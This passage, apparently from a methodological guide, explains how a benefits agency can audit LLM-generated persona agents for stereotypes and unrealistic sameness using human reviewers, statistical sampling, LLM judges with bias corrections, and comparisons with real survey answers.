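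Reviewers' group membership can also affect how they rate content that isn't about their group. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, and that images of women didn't explain the difference. Women on a panel may therefore flag more profiles of every kind than men do.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a member's opinion as final, but not a reason to leave members out. If a Polish-born reviewer says that hardly anyone she knows sends money home, agency staff can compare the profiles with what Polish residents wrote about themselves. The comparison will show if she is wrong, but staff may never make it if nobody on the panel raises the question.

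General raters are the easiest to recruit and are useful for questions that require no special knowledge. One of Lazik and colleagues' readers noticed phrases repeated across profiles, and another didn't believe the profile of a man whose hobby was reading biographies of business leaders. But general raters are also the most likely to accept a familiar stereotype as realistic, so their approval is weak evidence that a profile is realistic.

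The agency could use all three kinds of reviewer to audit the Polish-born agents. Two benefits advisers from outside the project could check whether the agents' circumstances are plausible. Five Polish-born residents who differ in age, job and years in the country could read the batches for moods, motives and life stories. Several general raters could look for repetition and compare the paired profiles. The agency should pay everyone, including the residents, whom organisations often expect to do this kind of work as a favour.

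### Testing the reviewers first

The agency can test its reviewers on self-descriptions whose faults are already known. Staff take some of the self-descriptions that real people wrote for the audit and add a fault from the rubric to half of them. They might turn a man's account of a difficult year into praise for his resilience, or make a deaf accountant mention her deafness in every sentence. Someone who knows the group should help, because staff might otherwise produce only caricatures that anyone would catch.

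Staff should make these changes by hand, because reviewers who spot AI writing might flag a profile for its style without noticing the fault. Readers in Lazik and colleagues' study recognised AI writing by words such as "honed". The reviewers also shouldn't know who wrote each text. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of tweets with reclaimed slurs, people's decisions to report a tweet as hate speech depended heavily on whether they assumed its author belonged to the group the slur targets.

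Staff then calculate, for each reviewer and each group, the share of altered texts the reviewer flagged and the share of unaltered texts the reviewer passed. Faults that appear only across many profiles need a separate test with whole batches, such as forty texts in which far too many people send money home. The results will probably overstate somewhat how reliable reviewers are, since people who know they are taking a test tend to read carefully.

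The number of flags is hard to interpret without such a test. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), four annotators checked 210 profiles that a model had adapted to Hong Kong, Germany or the United States. They found possible stereotypes in nine, or 4.3 percent. Assuming no false alarms, the true rate is 4.3 percent if they caught every fault, but about 13 percent if they caught only a third, as the two designers did.

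## How many agents people must read

Reading 300 profiles is enough to find a fault that affects one agent in a hundred, but those 300 can easily include nobody from a small group. The benefits agency therefore has to decide how many of its 10,000 profiles people will read and how to choose them.

### The chance of finding a faulty profile

Let p be the share of profiles that are faulty, and s the sensitivity of the review. If staff draw a profile at random, the chance that it is faulty and that reviewers flag it is p × s. The chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − ps, and the chance that it doesn't happen n times in a row is (1 − ps)ⁿ. So the chance of finding at least one faulty profile is

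1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the profiles are faulty, a perfect reviewer who reads 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Real reviewers miss some faults, and one who catches 60 percent of faulty profiles has an 84 percent chance. Each of the two designers in the earlier example, who caught a third of the stereotyped profiles, would have a 63 percent chance.

The formula doesn't include the size of the whole set, so auditors who read 300 random profiles learn about as much about the fault rate in a set of a million as in a set of 10,000.

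The formula also ignores false alarms. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of sound profiles, a sample of 300 will produce about 15 false flags. Veterinarians have the same problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease but can't test every animal. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) report in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that veterinarians usually leave false alarms out of the calculation because somebody follows up every positive test. The agency can do the same by checking each flag against the human texts before counting it as a fault.

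### When reviewers find nothing

If perfect reviewers read 300 profiles and find no faults, the fault rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 percent. This limit is the fault rate p at which they would have a 5 percent chance of finding no faults in n profiles. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

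If reviewers who catch every fault find none in 300 profiles, up to 1 percent of the set, or 100 of the agency's agents, could still be faulty. If reviewers miss some faults, the limit is 3/(ns), where n is the number of profiles read and s is the share of faulty profiles that reviewers catch. At 60 percent sensitivity, the limit rises to about 1.7 percent, or 167 agents, and reviewers would have to read 500 profiles to bring it back to 1 percent.

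Before anyone starts reading, the agency should choose the rate it wants to rule out and add it to the one-page specification. Veterinarians call this rate the design prevalence. Without it, "we found no stereotypes" leaves unclear how common stereotypes could still be among the agents.

Measuring how common a fault is requires a different sample size from detecting it. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses a pool of 457,000 personas to generate examples of hate speech for training detectors. Three annotators each checked 400 profiles that a model had extracted from posts on the forum 4chan, and the paper reports that 3.2 percent were flagged as stereotypical. The standard formula gives 385 as the sample needed to estimate any share to within five percentage points, and the team rounded up. A five-point margin would be poor for a rate of 3 percent, but the formula assumes a share of 50 percent, where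 the margin is widest. If the 3.2 percent is a share of profiles, the plausible range is roughly 2 to 5.5 percent, not counting faults that the annotators missed.

### Small groups need their own sample

A random sample of 300 profiles contains, on average, 1.2 of the agency's 40 young disabled agents, and about 30 percent of such samples contain none. Reviewers would have to read about 720 random profiles for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

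Suppose the model wrote ten of these 40 as brave young people who inspire everyone around them. Those ten make up 0.1 percent of the set, so even a perfect reviewer who reads 300 random profiles has only a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one. The agency could report a very low fault rate even though a quarter of its young disabled agents were caricatures.

Cattle diseases are also more common in some groups than in others, so veterinarians can test the animals at highest risk more heavily, as Meletis and colleagues explain. The agency can do something similar with a stratified sample, in which staff divide the agents into groups that don't overlap and draw a separate sample from each. In this invented example, an agent that fits two groups goes into the one listed first.

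| Group | Agents | Profiles read | Agents represented by each profile | Faulty profiles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 and disabled | 40 | 40 | 1 | 10 (25%) |
| Carers who rent | 300 | 60 | 5 | 6 (10%) |
| Limited English | 400 | 60 | 6.7 | 9 (15%) |
| Everyone else | 9,260 | 140 | 66.1 | 7 (5%) |

Reviewers found faults in 32 of the 300 profiles, or 10.7 percent. This overstates the rate in the whole set, because reviewers read a larger share of the profiles in the groups with the most faults. To correct for this, staff multiply the number of faulty profiles in each group by the number of agents each profile represents. The result is 10 + 30 + 60 + 463, or 563 faulty agents, which is 5.6 percent of the set.

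The overall figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample. This loss of precision is a reasonable tradeoff for learning that a quarter of one group is faulty.

Reading all 40 young disabled agents eliminates sampling error for that group, but reviewers can still miss faulty profiles. If three profiles were faulty, reviewers with 60 percent sensitivity would miss all three about 6 percent of the time. So even if they flagged none of the 40, two or three could still be faulty.

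### What the reading costs

A reviewer should take about four minutes per profile to read 150 words, answer the rubric's questions and copy out the words that justify each "yes". At that speed, three reviewers who each read the same 300 profiles need 60 hours in total. Reading all 10,000 would take them 2,000 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work each, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end.

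The table shows the chance of finding at least one faulty profile when 1 percent are faulty. Sensitivity is for the three reviewers together.

| Profiles read | Hours, three reviewers | 100% sensitivity | 60% sensitivity | 33% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 63% | 45% | 28% |
| 300 | 60 | 95% | 84% | 63% |
| 500 | 100 | 99% | 95% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 200 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 96% |

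At 60 percent sensitivity, reading 500 profiles instead of 300 takes 40 more hours and cuts the chance of missing the fault from 16 percent to 5 percent. The extra time seems justified for a chatbot that will advise people about their rent money, but it would be excessive for a soft drink.

The agency could save time by giving each reviewer different profiles. If each reviewer independently catches 60 percent of faults, three people reading the same profile will together catch 94 percent. Reading 300 profiles three times each gives a 94 percent chance of finding a fault present in 1 percent of profiles, while reading 900 profiles once each gives a 99.6 percent chance. But with only one reader per profile, nobody would notice what a particular reviewer tends to overlook. A sensible compromise is for all three reviewers to read the profiles in small groups and divide up the rest.

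Some sets are far too large for people to review this way. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion profiles, about one for every person in the world. Three reviewers per profile, at four minutes each, would need nearly a million working years. The team released 999,847 of the profiles. Of these, 599,847 are based on sources about real people, such as Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews and survey answers. A program generated the other 400,000 by sampling from probabilities.

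Most of the checking was automatic. A filter with 21 rules checked about 10 billion original records for contradictions and rejected 239,310, or one in 42,000. Six people then rated 100 profiles on questions such as whether the source supported the stated attributes, and the average rating was 4.1 out of 5. All 100 profiles were based on real people, so the ratings don't measure the quality of the 400,000 synthetic profiles, and none of the questions was about stereotyping. Even if the raters had looked for stereotypes and found none, the fault rate could still be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three, or 18,000 of the profiles based on real people.

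A larger validation used 400 trials to test whether agents' behavior matched their profiles. It covered ten habits, including politeness, use of emoji and comments in computer code. With Claude Opus 4.8 playing the agents, 366 trials succeeded (91.5 percent), but the judge was also Claude Opus 4.8 and no person checked its verdicts. With GPT-5.6 Sol playing the agents, the success rate was 79 percent. In the trials with desktop apps, none of the five Opus agents that were supposed to be impolite behaved that way, which should concern an agency that wants to see how its chatbot treats rude claimants. Li, Hao and colleagues say that claims about real people need human validation.

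### Auditing the generator

At this scale, people can only audit the generator. They read its code, prompts and lists, change one input at a time, and read newly generated profiles. One decision can affect millions of agents. For example, the MatrAIx generator uses 6,999 links between attributes, such as one from region to English proficiency. A language model suggested links that the team might have overlooked, and people accepted or rejected each suggestion.

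Even an agency with 10,000 agents benefits from this approach. If only 40 of them are young and disabled, the agency can generate 100 more and read those as well.

The approach assumes that the profiles people read come from the same process as the agents in use. This stops being true when the vendor changes the model, edits a prompt or feeds in data from another region. The agency should record every such change and have people read a new sample after each one.

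The model that plays the agents matters too. In one MatrAIx task, agents with identical profiles looked at the prices of the note-taking app Notion. The share who chose a paid plan was 23 percent with Claude Opus 4.8, 76 percent with GPT 5.5 and 94 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. When agents had to state their age band, Haiku's answers always matched the profile, while those of the two larger models matched about one time in six, no better than guessing. The mismatch looks more like a technical fault than a lack of ability, but nobody would have found it by reading the profiles.

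The formulas so far also assume that the sampled profiles are independent of each other. If a generator writes 20 profiles per request, those 20 may share a quirk, much as cows in one herd share an infection. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of animals sampled per herd, and ρ measures how similar animals in the same herd are, from 0 (no more alike than animals from different herds) to 1 (identical). In Stevenson's example, which uses the cattle disease brucellosis, testing 20 animals per herd with a ρ of 0.09 raises the required sample from 545 animals to 1,477.

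If the agency read all 20 profiles from each of 15 requests and ρ were 0.1, D would be 2.9. The 300 profiles would be only as informative as about 103 independent ones, and after a clean result the plausible fault rate would be 2.9 percent instead of 1 percent. Staff can avoid this without reading more profiles by taking one profile from each of 300 requests.

### Faults that no single profile reveals

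Even a perfect reviewer who read every profile would miss what Xiao and colleagues, in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call persona collapse: agents with very different profiles behave alike. Besides the ethical scenarios described earlier, they gave their 1,144 agents a personality questionnaire with 44 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. An agent's answers place it at a point in a space with 44 dimensions. The team compared these points with those of 2,058 Americans who had answered the same questionnaire, using three measures:

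- Coverage: Draw a sphere around each person, just large enough to reach a set number of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one agent.
- Uniformity: Compare the distance from random points to the nearest agent with the distance from agents to their nearest fellow agent. The result, called the Hopkins statistic, is about 0.5 for a natural scatter and approaches 1 when agents form tight clusters with empty space between them.
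- Complexity: Estimate in how many independent directions neighbouring agents differ. If the agents all lay along one line, the result would be close to 1.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
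| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

None of the eight models came close to people on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, which its developers trained specifically for role-play, gave the middle answer 84 percent of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her would look best on uniformity and complexity alone, but its agents varied in ways that people don't and reached only 6 percent of the human spheres.

When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of agents from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity grew slowly and stayed far below the human values. They conclude that sets as large as MatrAIx wouldn't solve the problem either. They didn't test anything near that size, but the slow growth makes their conclusion plausible.

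Checking each agent against its profile can lead auditors to choose the wrong model. Qwen3-32B followed the assigned personality traits most closely, but its agents who were high and low on a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average. Psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. The gap is partly due to the profiles, which described each trait only as low, neutral or high, so a model that follows them closely will produce clusters.

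Newer models do not seem to have solved this. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested agents from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People's scores vary, but the agents' scores were concentrated at full marks. Of the four models, Sonnet 5 gave wrong answers that were most like people's. This is a problem for a benefits agency testing its forms, because agents that never misread a question will make any form look easy.

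On the other hand, agents don't all sound the same. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple text classifier correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a post 32.6 percent of the time, 14 times the rate expected by chance. But a classifier can recognise a beekeeper by the word "bees", so agents can be easy to tell apart and still lack the variety of real people.

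### Reading profiles side by side

Reviewers can see some of this sameness if they read a group's profiles together. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, wrote its agents' self-introductions to a fixed 11-part plan, so a reader could predict the next one after reading ten. The plan ran from a greeting through family, job, hardship and hobbies to a closing reflection.

A random sample rarely provides enough profiles for this. If 200 of the agency's 10,000 agents are Polish-born, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. The number needed depends on how strong the pattern is. Suppose 15 percent of Polish residents would mention sending money home. In a batch of 40 realistic profiles, about six would mention it, and chance alone would produce 12 or more only about 1 percent of the time. If 31 of 40 agents mention it, the fault is obvious. If the agents' true rate is 30 percent, twice the realistic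 rate, a batch of 40 will contain 12 or more mentions only 56 percent of the time. With 100 profiles and an equally strict threshold, reviewers would catch the excess about nine times in ten.

Software can help choose which profiles reviewers compare. It converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds each profile's nearest neighbour. Staff can then give reviewers the closest pairs. These pairs can include profiles that tell the same story in different words, which the marked-words method misses.

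Staff can also use embeddings to pick a varied selection. *PersonaHate* starts with one random persona and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. This took 30 seconds and gave an average distance to the nearest neighbour of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for a random selection of the same size. Reviewers who read such a selection quickly see the full range of a group, but it is unsuitable for estimating rates, as is the agency's extra set.

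Varied profiles are a good start, since *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that more widely spread sets of personas tend to give more widely spread responses. But Xiao and colleagues deliberately varied their profiles and their agents still clustered, so staff should run the same comparison on what the agents say to the chatbot. As a baseline, they need human texts of similar length. The two sets should also be the same size, because nearest neighbours get closer as a set grows.

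Similarity scores can miss a pattern that people would see. When Xiao and colleagues measured how many opening sentences were unique, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.72 and Qwen3-30B-A3B 0.75, which suggests that they were about equally varied. But in the rest of the text, Llama kept to the same 11 parts, while Qwen rearranged or dropped parts to suit each agent's story.

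## Using language models to screen profiles

Three reviewers would need about 17 weeks to read all 10,000 of the benefits agency's profiles, but a language model can do it in an afternoon. The usual approach is therefore to have an LLM judge read every profile and people read the ones it flags. People should also read a random sample of the profiles the judge passes, because otherwise they can't tell how many faults it missed.

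### What the flagged profiles don't reveal

Suppose the judge flags 80 of every 1,000 profiles and passes 95 percent of the sound ones. The agency doesn't know the judge's sensitivity, which could be 70 or 40 percent.

| Per 1,000 profiles | If sensitivity is 70% | If sensitivity is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged and faulty | 32 | 34 |
| Passed | 920 | 920 |
| Passed but faulty | 14 | 51 |
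| All faulty profiles | 46 | 86 |

Staff who read only the flagged profiles would find 32 faulty ones in the first case and 34 in the second, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart. The difference is in the passed profiles, where a random sample of 300 would contain four or five faulty ones in the first case and about 17 in the second.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that checked software agents handling transactions and had even lower sensitivity. If a judge catches about a fifth of faults and flags 10 percent of cases, the true fault rate could be from 29 to 56 percent. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and without human labels that result sets no upper limit on the fault rate.

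Reviewers should get the flagged and passed profiles in one shuffled stack, without the judge's verdicts. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, annotators first labelled the conversations without help. They then saw the judge's label and reasons for the cases where they had disagreed with it, and often found its label acceptable. The study can't show whether the judge was right or its reasons were just persuasive.

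### Realistic profiles can still be stereotypes

A language model judge can also give correct answers when it has been given the wrong question. Paglieri and colleagues built their generator to cover the full range of people. To check that it didn't do so by inventing incoherent ones, they asked three models whether 1,000 of its profiles were realistic. Gemini 3 Flash rated 99.2 percent as realistic, Claude 4.5 Haiku 97.7 percent and GPT 5.4 Mini 93.0 percent. The few rejected profiles had mildly implausible combinations of traits, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge fund professional.

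This is good evidence that the generator doesn't write gibberish, but weaker evidence that the profiles are realistic, because the paper reports no human ratings of the same profiles and GPT 5.4 Mini rejected nearly nine times as many as Gemini did. It doesn't show whether the profiles are stereotyped, since a judge that reads one profile at a time could pass 150 versions of Marek. A realism test might even favour stereotypes by rejecting unexpected combinations, such as a single mother who is a surgeon.

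Another reason to expect this is that language models learn by predicting text, and a stereotype is often the most predictable thing to write about a group. If models used as judges favour text they find predictable, they will tend to rate stereotypes as plausible.

*Who Judges Matter* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for the first half of that argument. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers to general questions, and no model judged its own text. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, word for word. Accounting for predictability reduced the same-family effect by 61 percent, though this doesn't prove that predictability causes the effect. The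 study didn't test judgments of profiles or stereotypes, so the second half of the argument is still an inference.

### Filters for other faults

*HACHIMI* put its profiles through several automatic checks, but no one tested them for stereotypes. Its generator wrote a million profiles of students in grades 1 to 12. A program checked each draft against rules, for example that a student's age suits the grade, and sent faulty drafts back for revision. In a sample of about 150,000 finished profiles, none had a serious error and 0.06 percent triggered a warning. Before release, the team also screened the profiles for toxic language and for personal data, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and discarded or regenerated what the filters flagged.

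These are sensible checks, but a toxicity filter will miss flattering stereotypes. One of HACHIMI's quality measures could even favor stereotyped profiles, because profiles do well on it when the descriptions of students' values, creativity and mental health match their academic level. If these traits match academic level more closely in the profiles than among real students, the profiles stereotype weak students.

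A toxicity filter can also cause under-representation. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested several hate speech detectors on text about different groups. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one whose author was glad to be gay. A generator that discards everything such a filter flags will lose many of its gay agents, so the agency should repeat its counts after any filtering.

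### Judges and their own output

The easiest judge to use is the model that wrote the profiles, but it may be too lenient. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own text higher than its quality justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own text lower. *UDA* (2025) found a wider spread on a set of general chatbot questions, where judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 percent too low to 90 percent too high. These models are now old, and a newer one could err in either direction.

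Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested newer models on a task much like writing profiles. Twelve models received three facts about a person and wrote texts such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, classified 143,616 claims from these texts as grounded in the facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes or fabrications. On average across the models, it labelled 10.5 percent of claims as stereotypes and 31.1 percent as fabrications. A typical stereotype was that a software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design.

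The models also audited their own texts. Qwen3-8B put 13.0 percent of its claims in the two bad categories, while the judge put 48.7 percent there. Kimi-K2.5 was stricter than the judge, at 58.2 percent against 43.1. Models that reported fewer problems tended to have more, but with only twelve models this could be chance. Self-audits were better at identifying a model's own worst texts than at comparing models, so the agency could use one to decide what to read first, but not to choose between generators.

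In Paglieri and colleagues' realism test, a Google model wrote the profiles, and the most lenient of the three judges was also a Google model. That could easily be a coincidence, but it is safer to use a judge from a different company than the model that writes the profiles.

### How well judges agree with people

Language models used as judges can agree with people almost perfectly when the categories are explicit. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each sorted 720 responses into "equal", "privileged" and "marginalized", and they agreed on 98.8 percent of them. The author knew the study's hypotheses but not the model's labels.

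Agreement is lower when the task requires interpretation. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared two judges with the majority view of four people on 100 stories, using three measures of gender bias. The judges matched the majority 69 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the measure. People disagree about such cases too. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two authors labelled 150 responses, and GPT-5.4-mini agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. When the judge labelled 200 responses a second time, its stereotyping label changed for 6 percent, mostly borderline cases.

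The choice of test cases can make a judge look more accurate than it is. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) chose its judge for rating stereotypes based on accuracy on cases where both human annotators had given the same label. This leaves out the hard cases, which the judge would still have to rate in use.

The sample in Sun and colleagues' validation makes the judge look more sensitive than it probably is. One person labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels, and called 94 of them stereotypes. The judge had caught 85 of these, an apparent sensitivity of 90 percent. But the sample contained 100 claims from each of the judge's four categories, although the judge had labelled only about a tenth of all claims stereotypes. The sample therefore overrepresents the stereotypes that the judge caught. Weighting each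 category by its real share lowers the sensitivity to about 76 percent, though this estimate is rough because it depends on only nine missed claims. The agency would make the same mistake if it pooled its flagged and passed samples without weighting them.

### Differences between groups

As with model-inferred demographics, an overall figure can hide groups for which the judge works badly. In the most relevant study, Le Jeune and colleagues had the models that wrote their stories rate the same associations for harm as the human raters did. The average ratings of models and people correlated at 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The models rated stereotypes about age, education, employment, income, religion and immigration status as less harmful than people did, and gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful. The gaps were modest, at most 0.31 points on a five-point scale,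 but they affect most of the attributes a benefits agency cares about. Models from different companies shared the pattern, so changing the judge wouldn't remove it. About 90 percent of the UK raters were White, so another panel might disagree with the models about other attributes.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, isolated the effect of the group named in a statement by filling each of 421 sentence templates from a hate speech detection test with seven different groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 95 percent, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models often described the statements about women as personal dislike. Adding a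 definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

A panel of language models would help less than a panel of judges whose errors were independent. All four models were wrong about the same sentence 9.5 times as often as independent errors would predict. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models labeled as hate speech but the benchmark did not, so they partly reflect a disagreement about definitions.

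Other tests also found that hate speech detection varied by target group. According to *PersonaHate*, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85 percent of hateful texts about religion but 73 percent of those about sexuality. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B caught 52 percent of hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people and only 24 percent of those about Muslims. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), however, found no group for which a judge's agreement with people was consistently worse. But when that judge rated replies one at a time, its overall agreement was barely above chance, so there was little room for it to be worse for any group.

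Hate speech is also blunter than the praise and repetition in synthetic profiles, so model judges may do worse on profiles. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland et al., 2025) found that four models recognised language about autism but often missed its offensive connotations, because they relied on keywords whereas people considered the context.

Human raters from different countries sometimes disagree. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), 130 disabled people in the US and 45 in India rated social media comments for ableism from 0 to 10. "It's amazing how positive you are!" averaged 5.3 among the Americans and 1.6 among the Indians, many of whom found such remarks encouraging. On average, four American models rated the ableist comments higher than either group did, while four models built for Indian languages mostly rated them lower. Mentioning India in the prompt did not significantly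 change most models' ratings. A model judge that agrees with disabled Americans may therefore misjudge what disabled people in the agency's region would object to.

Staff might try telling the judge to read as a Polish-born resident would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that this kind of prompt brings judges' ratings closer to those of some groups and further from those of others, so staff would have to test the prompt for each group.

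### Correcting the flagged share

If staff know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true fault rate from the share of profiles it flags. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

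Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. If a model flags 8 percent of profiles, with a specificity of 95 percent and a sensitivity of 70 percent, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.65, or 4.6 percent. If the sensitivity is 40 percent, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.35, or 8.6 percent.

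Suppose a language model judge flags 8 percent of the British-born agents and 8 percent of the Polish-born ones. If its sensitivity is 70 percent for the first group and 40 percent for the second, faults are nearly twice as common among the Polish-born agents. Applying the 70 percent figure to both groups would hide this difference. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly warns that, in content moderation, correcting for a judge's errors goes wrong if its error rates depend on the kind of content.

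The correction also needs many human labels. If staff measured the judge on 100 faulty and 100 sound profiles, the margin of error around the 4.6 percent estimate would be about six percentage points under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, too wide for the estimate to be useful. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all profiles are sound and a small error in the false alarm rate affects them all. If the specificity were 93 percent instead of 95, the estimate would drop from 4.6 to 1.6 percent. With 1,000 sound profiles instead of 100, the margin would shrink to about two points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot and then adding whichever kind of label reduces the margin more.

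For a single set of agents, it is easier to skip the formula. Reviewers can read 200 of the 800 flagged profiles and 300 of the 9,200 passed ones. Staff then multiply each group's fault rate by the group's size and add the results. The resulting estimate of the overall fault rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, assuming that the reviewers make no mistakes. Reading 500 random profiles without a judge would give a margin of 1.8 points, so the judge improves the estimate only a little. It helps much more with finding faulty profiles to repair. The 800 flagged profiles include about 323 faulty ones, and people would have to read about 7,000 random profiles to find as many.

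### Testing the judge on each group

The agency needs about 100 faulty texts per group to measure the judge's sensitivity to within ten percentage points. Its 200 Polish-born agents would provide only about 17, even at the higher rate, but it can reuse the altered self-descriptions from the test of the human reviewers. Following Wang and Song, staff should also add the same fault to texts about different groups. For instance, they could insert a sentence that turns hardship into praise into otherwise identical descriptions of a Polish-born, a deaf and a British-born accountant. If the judge flags only some of the versions, the difference must be due to the group.

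Faults that staff add on purpose may be easier to spot than those a generator produces, so the test will probably overstate somewhat how well the judge detects faults. The unaltered texts will show whether the judge flags people just for mentioning who they are. Staff should repeat the test whenever they change the judge's model or prompt.

For small groups, having a person read every profile is simpler than relying on the judge. A reviewer could read all 740 profiles of young disabled people, carers who rent and people with limited English in about 49 hours, and the judge could screen the other 9,260.

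## Comparing the agents' answers with those of real people

An agent can give a wrong answer even when every detail in its profile is accurate. Suppose one of the benefits agency's agents represents a 58-year-old woman who rents a flat, left school at 16 and cares for her mother. Her profile doesn't mention whether she would give a chatbot her bank details, so the language model predicts her answer from training data about similar people. In the audit's fifth step, staff test these predictions by asking agents and real people the same questions and comparing their answers.

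### Why a correct total is not enough

Suppose half of the region's adults own their homes and half rent, and the question is whether they trust the agency to treat them fairly. Among real people, 55 percent of owners and 45 percent of renters say yes. Among the agents, 90 percent of owners and 10 percent of renters do. Both totals are 50 percent, so staff who compared only the totals would find no error. The agency might then spend money winning over renters, although real renters are only slightly less trusting than owners.

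| Population | Owners who say yes | Renters who say yes | Total | Variation due to housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 55% | 45% | 50% | 1% |
| Agents, exaggerated difference | 90% | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Agents, no difference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Agents, reversed difference | 45% | 55% | 50% | 1% |

In the bottom row, even the size of the difference is right, but the wrong group is more trusting. Staff therefore need to compare the total, each group's answers, the differences between groups, and the spread of answers within each group. On a yes-or-no question, the share of a group that says yes determines the spread, since owners' answers are more alike when 90 percent say yes than when 55 percent do. On a scale from 0 to 10, staff have to measure the spread separately, because agents can have the right average even if they all choose the same number.

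Research teams don't always compare results across demographic groups. *Missing the Margins* (2025), a literature review, found that 29 percent of papers claim that language models are representative, and that 30 percent of those papers did not test the claim across several demographic groups.

Errors within groups can be much larger than the error in the total. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes an earlier test in which synthetic samples came within four percentage points of the real totals on common political questions. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight, the survey company that published the report, sells access to human respondents, so it has an interest in this result. Some of the 30-point error may be noise in the human data, because a subgroup of 40 respondents has a margin of error of about 15 points.

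### Less accurate than the average

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) reports the most worrying result for a benefits agency. Three leading models answered survey questions as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The study compared their answers with those of the same groups in ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada, on topics including health, crime and technology use. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's average answer across all groups would have been.

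In the example of owners and renters, the agents do worse than a method that ignores the groups. Giving both groups the average of 50 percent is off by 5 points for each. The agents correctly show more trust among owners than renters, but they are off by 35 points for each group. In this example, where the total is right, agents beat the average only if they show more trust among owners and their gap between the groups is less than twice the real one.

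Ratto also found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or without jobs, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Many of the agency's claimants belong to these groups. Disadvantage can't fully explain the errors, because Smith reports that Republicans were among the groups with especially large errors in the Pew Research Center's experiment. The three models in Ratto's study distorted groups in different ways, sometimes on the same question, so an agency that switches models has to repeat the test.

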